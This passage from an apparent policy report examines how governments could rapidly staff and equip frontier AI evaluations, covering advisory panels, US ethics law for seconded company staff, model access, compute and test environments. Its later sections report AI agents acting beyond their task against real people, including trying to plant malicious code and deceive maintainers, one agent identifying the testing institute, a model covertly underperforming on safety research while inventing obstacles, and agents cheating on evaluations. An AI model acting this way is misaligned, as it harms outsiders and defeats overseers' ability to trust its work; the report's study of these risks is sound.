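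An evaluator may also have to judge its own earlier work. Suppose METR told Anthropic that a model's safeguards were adequate, and somebody broke them a week after release. METR would know more about those safeguards than almost anyone, but it would have an interest in showing that its first assessment was reasonable. A government could ask METR to explain what it had tested, then have another group run the new tests.

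A government that called Apollo or Transluce over the New Year might also find their best people working at OpenAI, and unavailable unless OpenAI agreed to release them. Apollo has six people there, equal to about a third of the technical staff it had in the 2025 survey. If they started soon after the announcement on 16 November, they will be busy until about March 2027. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December and stay until mid-January.

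METR's projects don't show that it could produce a full assessment in days. It collected the evidence for its four-company study from 16 February to 16 March and published the report in May. That study was a much bigger job than testing one model, but its timeline suggests that a retainer should cover something narrower than a full assessment, such as running METR's existing tests and reading the logs.

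Governments should also agree on methods with the evaluators they retain. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported.

Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments could use the occasion to ask for a crisis clause.

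### The EU's scientific panel

A panel advises officials on the evidence, which academics can usually fit around their jobs more easily than two weeks of testing. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office with the most capable models. The Commission planned for up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms and took applications until September 2025. Members must be independent of every company that provides AI models or systems.

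The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or is powerful enough to fall under the act's strictest rules for models. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then decides whether to act, and can demand information from the company or evaluate the model. An alert alone does not restrict the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs.

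This could give the Commission an early warning, but the next steps may be slow. Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It may also hold talks with the company before asking for access. The law lets the Commission appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation themselves, but the EU would still have to provide the computers, tools and time.

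The panel has little activity to judge so far. The rules on alerts and Commission evaluations began to apply only on 2 August 2026, so it has been able to use its main power for about four months.

### Britain's SAGE

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has advised the government in several crises. It has no fixed membership. When the government's emergency committee, COBR, needs scientific advice, it can activate SAGE, and the government's chief scientific adviser brings together experts on that threat. The government could use the same system in an AI emergency without a new law.

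SAGE has usually met quickly, though not always. In 2010 it first met about a week after volcanic ash from Iceland began closing British airspace. The next year it met within days of the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. It held its first meeting on COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, more than a week before Britain confirmed its first cases.

Meeting early did not guarantee good decisions. In 2021 two House of Commons committees criticised early British policy on COVID-19 for groupthink, and thought SAGE had heard too little from experts abroad. The government did not publish the names of SAGE's participants until May 2020, so other scientists could not easily see which fields were missing. In November 2025 the official COVID-19 inquiry reported that ministers had not given SAGE clear objectives, and recommended recruiting experts openly. An AI panel that drew on one small circle of researchers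 could easily repeat these mistakes.

The inquiry also described the heavy workload of the scientists, most of whom advised the government unpaid on top of their normal jobs. A few meetings after a capability jump would be much less demanding, but a government that expects academics to give up whole weeks should pay their universities to release them.

An American version of SAGE would normally have to give 15 days' public notice before meeting, because federal law requires this of outside advisory committees. Agencies can give less notice in exceptional circumstances, and they can consult experts individually without forming a committee.

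### Advice and testing

A panel would have helped in the dispute over how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. In CAISI's figures, it scored well ahead of GPT-5.5 on one test and slightly behind on another. Experienced researchers could have explained to ministers in an afternoon why the results differed and which test mattered more for hospitals or banks. They could also have asked which version of the model UK AISI had tested, which apparently remained unsettled for a month.

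They could not have produced those figures in an afternoon. SAGE relied on others to collect data and on separate modelling groups to run the calculations. An AI panel would likewise depend on evaluators with accounts, computers and access to the model. If the panel met on the second day of a crisis and testing had not begun, it would have little to discuss except the company's own results.

A government could therefore have evaluators on retainer start testing on the first day, with a few panel members reviewing their plan that evening to point out missing tests. The full panel would meet once there were results to discuss. This would make use of academics who could spare only a few hours, and the evaluators would not have to stop work to explain every detail to officials.

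## Can staff of AI companies assess frontier models without a conflict of interest?

Staff of AI companies can help with almost every part of an assessment, but they have a conflict of interest whenever the result could affect their employer's finances. US law bars them from government work on their own employer's model in nearly all cases, and sometimes from work on a competitor's. They are most useful, and do the least harm, when they show how to get a model to perform at its best and someone else interprets the results.

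### Why a government would want them

The people who built a model know which version is running, which tools it needs to perform at its best and which safeguards failed during development. If UK AISI did test a weaker version of Claude Mythos Preview in April, an Anthropic engineer working with the testers could have pointed this out on the first day. Staff of a rival company know less about the model, but they have spent years testing similar ones and may need only hours to build a test set-up that would take an academic a week.

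There are also too few evaluators outside AI companies. In the earlier example, dropping the condition about financial interests raised the number of available evaluators from four to ten.

OPM's director, Kupor (2026), argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that the government shuts itself off from the skills of most US workers by making people choose between a public and a private career. Federal employees are less than 2% of the US workforce. His Tech Force programme also borrows staff from companies, and they take leave and keep their shares, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies taking part, and reports that OPM wants more than 100 managers from partner companies. Evaluating frontier models is not on the programme's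 list of typical projects, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks it would fit well.

### What could go wrong

An evaluator could protect her employer without falsifying anything, by choosing the easier of two tests, stopping her search for new prompts a day early, or interpreting an ambiguous log favorably. She might not notice she was doing it, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with her report.

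Staff assessing a rival's model may be tempted to keep attacking it until something breaks, then describe an ordinary flaw as an alarming one. Their motives can be hard to judge from outside. Findings by Amazon researchers led to the export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June. Amazon develops its own models, but Masnick (2026) points out that it is also one of Anthropic's biggest investors. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. No public evidence shows that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic, and its investment gave it a reason not to. If OpenAI engineers on loan to the Commerce Department had written the same report, far more people would have suspected their motives.

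Exposure to trade secrets is a separate problem, which arises even when the evaluator is fair. A thorough assessment may reveal how a rival trained its model, and the evaluator will soon return to her own company to help design a competing one. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but she will still remember if an approach her own team had abandoned worked for the rival.

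Staff seconded from AI companies could also influence later rules. Tests that officials choose in a hurry may become standard, so a secondee could favour tests on which her employer's models do well. She would also return to her employer knowing the government's private test questions.

Finally, people may reject a sound assessment because of who wrote it, even if nobody did anything wrong. If a government leaves a powerful model on sale after the developer's own staff wrote the report clearing it, hospitals and banks have little reason to feel reassured.

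### The US rules

Three sections of the federal criminal code, title 18 of the US Code, matter most. Section 208 makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. Running tests or giving advice can count as taking part, so an employee can violate the section even if a superior makes the final decision. Section 208 explicitly covers special government employees.

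According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), an outside employer's financial interests count as the employee's own, even if the outside job is unpaid. An engineer on leave from an AI company therefore has a conflict even if she owns no shares in it. Shares owned by her spouse also count as hers.

Section 209 bans outside pay for government work, and both the payer and the recipient can go to prison. This worried OPM because technology companies pay much of their staff's income in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive in instalments if they stay. Someone on leave for Tech Force would keep receiving shares from a company while working for the government.

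The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded in March that employees on leave to work for the government can generally keep vesting in their company's stock units. Units granted before government service can vest on their original schedule because they reward earlier work. The company must not treat employees on government leave better than those on comparable leave, and should make any discretionary grants before it nominates someone. The opinion assumes a large, listed company with many kinds of customers and does not consider start-ups, so it gives an engineer at a young AI company less certainty than one at Microsoft.

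The opinion also assumes that borrowed staff will stay out of every matter affecting their employer. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW, "that's where the danger is", and said that in his day someone who held AI stock could not have advised the government on AI. Tech Force staff are supposed to work on separate technical projects without making policy, and Kupor told Fortune (2026) that OPM would keep them away from purchasing decisions. Those limits make sense for people who modernise computer systems, but they do less to prevent conflicts for an evaluator, whose technical findings may decide whether a product stays on the market.

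Section 207 permanently bars people who leave government from representing anyone before it on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part. An engineer who had tested a model for CAISSI could go back to developing models, but could not later argue a company's case to officials over that assessment. MIT's lawyers interpret the rule more strictly and warn staff that they may have to avoid the matter altogether, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The permanent ban covers only matters involving specific parties, so someone who helped write a general testing standard could later lobby to change it, unless a separate one-year ban for senior staff applied.

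### What special government employee status changes

An agency can make someone a special government employee if, before the person starts, it expects in good faith that they will stay within the 130-day limit. It does not need permission from OPM or the ethics office. If an emergency unexpectedly extends the person's work past the limit, they keep the status for the rest of that year. A two-week assessment is well within the limit.

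| Rule | Regular employee | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208: matters affecting own or employer's finances | Banned | Banned |
| Section 209: outside pay for government work | Banned | Allowed |
| Representing others before the government while serving | Mostly banned | Banned for matters the person worked on, and for more of the agency's matters after 60 days' service |
| Section 207: representing others on the same matter after leaving | Banned for life | Banned for life |

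The status therefore removes the obstacle that OPM took to the Justice Department. An AI company could keep paying an engineer's full salary during a short assignment, which makes recruitment much easier. But the status does not change section 208, which is the bigger problem.

These rules generally don't cover independent contractors, so an agency can take them on more quickly but has to write its own limits into the contract.

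### A researcher with unvested shares

Suppose CAISI appoints a researcher from company A as a special government employee for three weeks. She has $1 million in unvested stock units, and company A keeps paying her, which is legal.

Suppose CAISSI receives company A's new model in the first week. A company A employee working at CAISSI can't work on the model. Her company stock units have counted as a financial interest since she received them, and the exemption for small holdings of listed shares does not cover stock units. Giving them up would not remove the conflict while she still worked for the company. If she resigned from the company and lost the units, the conflict under section 208 would end, but for a year she would normally need an ethics official's approval to work on a matter involving her former employer.

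Company A could vest her shares early so that she could sell them before leaving. But a special payment of more than $10,000 to someone entering government can bar that person from working on matters involving the company for two years. An established company policy that treats everyone alike may avoid this.

Her remaining option is a waiver, which would require the official who appointed her to find that her interest was too small to be likely to affect her work. That would be hard to argue when she has $1 million in the company under assessment. A more generous kind of waiver lets an official weigh the need for the person against the conflict, but it is only for members of advisory committees, and she is on a testing team.

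In the second week, a competing model arrives from company B. Whether company A's employee can work on it depends on how the assessment could affect company A. If officials only want a routine comparison, the effect may be too remote to count as a conflict. If they are deciding whether to restrict the model, and company A sells the closest substitute, a restriction would probably bring company A customers, so she should not work on the assessment.

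Access to a competitor's secrets could be enough to disqualify an AI company's employee from assessing that competitor's model. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) gives the example of a special government employee whose company competes for transport contracts and who is offered a post with access to sensitive data on competitors. If the agency decides that this access would directly affect her finances, she can't do the main work of the post while keeping her company job unless she gets a waiver or exemption.

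Officials could easily disagree about the second week, and an ethics office might take days to decide. Meanwhile she could build test environments or fix tools that were not for either company's model, which would be useful but not what CAISSI most wanted from her.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. Departments expect secondees to declare their interests and follow the same standards of conduct as civil servants, and managers decide which work each person must avoid. This is quicker in an emergency, but it relies heavily on the judgment of a manager who badly needs the work done.

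Britain's rules on jobs after government are weakest when an AI secondment is most risky, which is when the secondee returns to their employer. Departing civil servants may need approval for a new job for up to two years after they leave, but the rules generally exempt secondees who return to their original employer and stay there. This exemption is sensible for a university lecturer, but an AI engineer could bring a rival's secrets back to a company that can use them.

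Informal safeguards against conflicts of interest can fail quickly. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, when he took a job at Anthropic. He resigned as chair in September 2026. The safeguards had lasted five days, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), and members of Parliament wanted to know how the arrangement had been cleared. An Anthropic employee assessing models for the government would probably face harder questions than Clifford, who chaired a funding body.

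The EU is stricter. It rules out secondments from companies, and the outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must be as independent of AI providers as members of its scientific panel. The AI Office can still ask a developer's engineers to explain their own model, but they can't join the team that assesses it. This avoids long arguments about individual cases, but it excludes most of the people with the newest skills.

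### Three American cases

In April, the administration removed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI. The Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. According to NDTV, press reports attributed Burns's removal to his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

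Burns's ties to the company were probably the reason, since the department gave no other specific one. But the reported objection was political, about a former employer that the administration was fighting. There is no public finding that Burns had broken an ethics rule or held a disqualifying interest. Experts considering joining a reserve may conclude that following the ethics rules won't protect them if their employer falls out of favour.

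At the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut spending and staff, outsiders with business interests gained influence quickly, and auditors could not establish whether they had followed the normal checks. The Government Accountability Office identified 206 DOGE personnel in the president's executive office between January 2025 and January 2026. Only 27 of them, about 13%, were special government employees, a status critics often associate with DOGE.

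GAO asked for financial disclosures and training records, and the president's office did not provide them. Nine other agencies gave information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training there and 38 had filed disclosures. Some of the rest should have done so at their home agencies. Ten agencies, including the Commerce Department, did not supply the information in time. The public therefore can't check whether anyone had an illegal conflict, and an AI surge could have the same problem if officials left the forms until after the emergency.

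Explanations other than hurry are possible, because agencies routinely handle the paperwork for special government employees. The executive branch had 38,913 such employees in 2023, and more than 30,000 filed confidential disclosures.

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. The Army wanted about 120 hours of advice a year from each, and said the four would not work on projects that could benefit their companies.

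Within days the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that Weil was involved, and a contract of that size takes much longer than a few days to prepare. Still, the timing made the arrangement easy to criticize. The Army could have reduced the damage by publishing what each officer was working on.

### Do financial ties change experts' judgement?

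There seems to be no study of this among AI evaluators, but there is much evidence from medicine. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of almost 1,400 people who advised the US drug regulator between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members without ties. If half of the members without ties voted in favour, about 60% of those with ties would do so. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds, which would raise the share to about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

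Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) combined studies of medical guidelines, advisory committees, opinion articles and reviews. Documents by authors with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product (95% interval 1.09 to 1.44). For advisory committees alone, the figure was 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45), which could be due to chance.

These studies can't show that money caused the difference, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by telling about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, at random, that they were working for the prosecution or the defence. The experts all scored the same offenders' files and were paid an ordinary fee for a day's work. On a psychopathy checklist that requires a lot of judgement, those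 who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was smaller on a scale that mostly counts facts, such as previous convictions.

Some AI tests, like the fact-counting scale, leave the scorer little room for bias, because a model either retrieves the hidden flag or doesn't. Reading logs, judging how serious a jailbreak is and deciding how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities leave much more room, as the psychopathy checklist does. An AI researcher's shares may also be worth thousands of times a day's fee, although nobody knows whether bias grows with the amount. But some researchers at AI companies worry a great deal about their employers' models and might judge them harshly.

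I wouldn't rely on these numbers for a precise forecast about AI, but I think they suggest a bias large enough to change a close decision and too small to hide a working demonstration of an attack.

### Which remedies help?

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness after a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | The evaluator's own financial stake | Unvested units can't be sold, and a job with the company is still a conflict |
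| Waiver | Makes the work legal | The bias and the bad appearance remain |
| Recusal (staying out of a matter) | Favouring an employer; sometimes harming a rival | Removes the people who know the model best |
| Information barrier | Rivals' secrets | Restricts access that good testing may need |
| Mixed team from rival companies | One company's bias | More competitors see the secrets |
| Technical support only | Control over the verdict | Helpers can still hold back what they know |
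| Publishing interests | Hidden ties | May not make advice any fairer |

Agencies normally consider a waiver only if neither recusal nor selling the shares is reasonable, according to *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*. Regular employees who have to sell can ask to defer the tax on their gains, but special government employees can't, so someone serving for two weeks could face a large tax bill. Recusal is cheaper and suits a large agency, where a colleague can take over, but a team of 20 may have no one able to do so.

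Publishing assessors' interests is worth doing but weak on its own. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested values about $4 higher than advisers paid for accuracy, and about $8 higher when they had to disclose this incentive. The people guessing discounted the advice, but not by enough. Professionals with reputations to protect may behave better than these volunteers, but an agency should not assume that a signed disclosure solves the problem.

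A team drawn from rival companies looks more promising, since drug advisers with ties to several competitors showed no bias towards any one of them. But each adviser's ties balanced out within one person, whereas team members from rival companies might argue or trade favours. The companies also share some interests, and all of them might prefer a report that gave the government no reason to regulate the industry.

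Limiting company staff to technical support probably works best, and the developer's own engineers can provide it without being seconded to the government. They can stay on the company's payroll, explain the model and suggest ways to improve its performance in tests, while government evaluators choose the tests and write the report. Because the engineers never become federal employees, section 208 does not apply to them. The government still depends on their candour, as it depended on BP's during the Deepwater Horizon spill.

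Evaluators can reduce that dependence by counting the highest score that an independent tester can reproduce, whoever first achieved it. If a developer's engineer held back, that would not lower the score a rival's engineer or an academic obtained. A rival could not invent a dangerous ability, because the independent tester would have to see it too. Rivals could submit their prompts and tools without seeing the model's internals, which would protect most of the developer's secrets.

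This method works for questions about what a model can do, but not for judging how much a particular jailbreak matters or whether a model is safe enough to sell. People with no stake in any AI company should make those judgements. They should be especially careful when nobody has found anything dangerous, since that is the result a developer's staff could most easily produce by keeping quiet.

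## What must be ready before the evaluators arrive?

Evaluators need the right version of the model, ready-made tests, enough computing power to run them, and a test environment from which a capable model can't harm outsiders. Each of these can take longer to arrange than calling up a reservist. A government that hasn't prepared them could have 20 cleared and impartial evaluators at their desks on the second day of a capability jump and still learn very little.

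### Model access

CISA's nine-week wait for Claude Mythos Preview shows that an agency may not have a model when it needs one. Once the agency has the model, its level of access determines which questions its evaluators can answer.

| Level of access | What an evaluator can learn | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product | How well the safeguards hold against the public | An account and high query limits |
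| Filters switched off | Abilities that the filters would block, unless the model itself refuses | The company's consent; a sealed test environment |
| A "helpful-only" version | Something close to the model's full ability | The same, with tighter rules for staff |
| Permission to fine-tune | What a well-equipped attacker could train the model to do | Training data and engineers |
| The weights, on government computers | How the model works inside; its answers to secret questions | A highly secure cluster and people to run it |

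A company that offers a model "without safeguards" may mean either the second or the third level. If the company has switched off only the filters, the model may still refuse a task, and a hurried evaluator could mistake the refusal for a lack of capability. Agencies should settle in advance which safeguards the company will remove.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, allow it to test models before and after release. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements also support testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

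Evaluators from across government may take part in this testing, which would help in a surge. A professor with a federal appointment would presumably qualify, but someone who works for an independent evaluator on retainer might not. CAISI should therefore ask each company, before a surge, whether people from outside government can take part.

Britain depends on voluntary access too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and lost early access for 17 days this autumn after the White House intervened. Britain's AI minister has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

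### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to early access in the United States, but only for models with advanced hacking ability. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of that ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

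A company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which get it early to help secure critical infrastructure. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Still, Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, even if they decline to share a model early. The NSA could presumably buy access to a model once it is on sale.

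Thirty days would be a big improvement on the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the order sets no minimum, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part or that reviews could be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money and left it unclear which organisations would do the technical work. It would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

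Some critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, so a company might well expect harmful consequences if it refuses. That pressure could give evaluators earlier access to a model, but a reluctant company can still be slow to answer their questions.

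The White House finished the framework for companies in early August and kept it private. The companies at its August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), and only participants would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate," a phrase quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who could read it. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official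 says* (2026).

This secrecy could slow a surge. Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure, and a university can't check whether its staff meet rules it hasn't seen. The government would have to get outside experts both cleared and approved under the framework before an emergency.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The order's text slightly weakens this objection, because three departments develop the tests together and the NSA's director must consult other officials. But none of them has a veto, and if the threshold were too high, dangerous models would pass as ordinary ones.

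A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step towards managing the risks more systematically. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the questions secret but have outsiders with security clearances rerun some of the tests. The FFRDC assessors that the federation proposes could do this.

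### Tests and software

Testing software must be ready in advance, because evaluators who have only a week can't use half of it writing their own. Inspect, the testing framework UK AISI released in 2024, lets evaluators write prompts, give a model tools, hold long exchanges with it and use another model to grade its answers. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Many borrowed experts would therefore already know it.

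UK AISI has since released related tools for isolating AI agents during tests and for searching the records of what they did. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook containing parts of the research software it uses for its own evaluations. The international network of AI institutes finished its first guidance on good practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A country with no evaluation team could use all of this but would still need engineers to install and maintain the software.

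The tests are harder to borrow, because developers may have trained their models on any that are public. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data.

Good tests also quickly become too easy. After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April, UK AISI began building harder cyber ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models in its title had solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

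Zero Energy was therefore useful, because it showed a clear difference between two generations of models. It may not do so again, because if the next model also succeeds every time, evaluators will learn only that it is at least as good as GPT-6 Astra on this range. An agency needs to keep at least one test in reserve that no current model can pass, and replace it whenever a model passes.

Evaluators also need something to compare a score with. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, compares results with those of earlier models and human experts. Agencies can collect both sets of results in quiet periods, though they will have to test the older models again if they give the new one more computing power.

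### How much computing does a test need?

UK AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, which allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a cyber range, provides a basis for a rough cost estimate. Suppose evaluators make ten attempts on each of two ranges, at an assumed price of $1 to $10 per million tokens. The assumed price varies widely because agents reread much of the same text at every step, and companies often charge much less for reread text than for new text.

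| Test | Attempts | Tokens, at most | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 10 attempts per range | 20 | 2 billion | $2,000 to $20,000 |
| New model and seven older ones, 10 attempts per range | 160 | 16 billion | $16,000 to $160,000 |
| New model and seven older ones, 80 attempts per range | 1,280 | 128 billion | $128,000 to $1.28 million |

The last row is there because ten attempts give a very imprecise success rate. If the true rate is about 30%, evaluators need roughly 80 attempts to measure it to within 10 percentage points. They can save money by stopping tests early once the results are clear, and UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that does this automatically.

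The middle row is close to what the institute does. In July it ran 122 attempts with seven models on two ranges, which would have used up to 12.2 billion tokens under the April limit. That much computing probably costs less than the staff. Ten evaluators cost $150,000 for two weeks at the earlier estimate of $1,500 each per working day.

Speed may be a bigger problem than cost. To get through 16 billion tokens in three days, the companies' servers would have to process about 60,000 tokens a second for the government alone. Customer demand may already leave a new model short of capacity, so the access agreement should reserve some capacity for evaluators.

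The limit of 100 million tokens could also be too low. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI has found that higher limits change both models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with far more computing per task than they ever used in training, which makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. Raising the limit tenfold would bring the cost of the largest test in the table to between $1.28 million and $12.8 million, and the upper figure exceeds CAISSI's regular annual budget.

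Classified work needs government computers, or private ones that meet the same standards. Evaluators can't send classified questions about nuclear weapons to a company's ordinary servers, and they can't study a model's weights unless someone hosts the model for them. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, based on figures from mid-2025, cites an estimate that a government evaluation cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced AI chips. Meta used far more, 16,000, to train one of its models.

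Even so, a cluster at the lower end might be too small for a surge. Companies don't publish the size of their best models, but a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. A cluster of 128 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold at most five copies. It would hold fewer in practice because a running model needs extra memory, so twenty evaluators would have to queue.

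Security is harder to provide than the chips. A government that hosts a frontier model's weights becomes a target for foreign spies, and the proposal cites a view that no existing data centre or AI company could keep out the most capable states. It recommends a core facility with no outside network connection, but construction would begin only 12 to 18 months into the plan. Until the facility is ready, CAISI could borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories, though the proposal allows up to six months to arrange this. If the government had no secure cluster when a jump came, its evaluators would probably have to test the model on the developer's systems.

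### Safe test environments

In July 2026 a routine hacking test at UK AISI went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a challenge on one of two cyber ranges. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters so it could measure the models' full capabilities.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside their task that were directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

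Several faults in the set-up contributed. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not succeed by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to keep their internet use within the task, since earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models and did not revisit the decision soon enough. These faults don't fully explain what happened, because an agent sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions.

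The institute also had no system for watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and ordinary security monitoring picked it up only on the 28th. Staff then shut everything down within about an hour.

One of the world's most experienced evaluation teams made these mistakes in a routine test. Newcomers working to a deadline would probably make more. They might copy an old configuration without asking whether it was safe for a much stronger model, or leave internet access on because a tool failed to install without it. A warning in the prompt is not enough protection. When UK AISI later replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

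The repairs also took time. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most of its evaluation work about nine weeks later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. Several teams and the National Cyber Security Centre worked on the problem. If AI hacking ability had jumped in August, Britain would have had plenty of qualified evaluators but no safe place to run their most important tests.

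A surge plan should include a test environment that already blocks unneeded connections, and someone with the authority to stop a run. The permanent team could check that environment with every new model. In April, an agent in one of UK AISI's own isolated environments worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite precautions.

### Can AI agents do some of the evaluators' work?

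AI agents could relieve the shortage of evaluators, since a government can start a hundred copies of one in minutes. Evaluators already routinely use models to grade answers and to search for prompts that defeat safeguards. After the July incident, AISI combined automated scanning of the 122 runs with close reading by experts. The same month it published a case study in which frontier models looked for security mistakes in its own research platform.

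In an emergency, AI agents would probably save the most time by reading logs. They could also adapt old tests and repair broken software, both of which take up much of an outside evaluator's first week. People would still have to decide what to test, judge how much a result matters, and negotiate with the company.

But agents may do poor work without telling anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% when matching tasks were presented as research to make models more capable. Staff had seen it invent obstacles and abandon working solutions. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this.

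OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, which some kinds of safety research seem to provoke. Evaluators' tasks could raise similar doubts, since an agent might be asked to defeat another model's safeguards or draw out that model's knowledge of weapons. An agent that quietly held back on such a task could make a dangerous model look harmless. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such drop, so the newest model is not always the best assistant.

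Agents that help with the assessment may also cheat. Some agents took shortcuts in UK AISI's hacking evaluations, and one helping evaluators might, for example, mark a log as read after skimming it. If a developer's model helps assess that developer's next one, officials should be as careful with it as they would be with the developer's staff.

Evaluators can check agents by mixing cases with known answers into their work, such as logs in which a model is known to have cheated. They can also give the same work to models from two companies and look into any disagreement. They should also reread a random sample themselves. If they reread 60 logs that an agent had passed and find no problems, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the passed logs has a problem. At an hour per log, four people could do this in two days.

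## Could allied governments lend each other evaluators?

A government that is short of evaluators could ask an ally for some. Ten governments belong to a network for testing AI models, and a few have agreed to look into exchanging staff. But none of their published agreements commits them to helping each other in an emergency, and an evaluator from abroad can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access.

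### The international network

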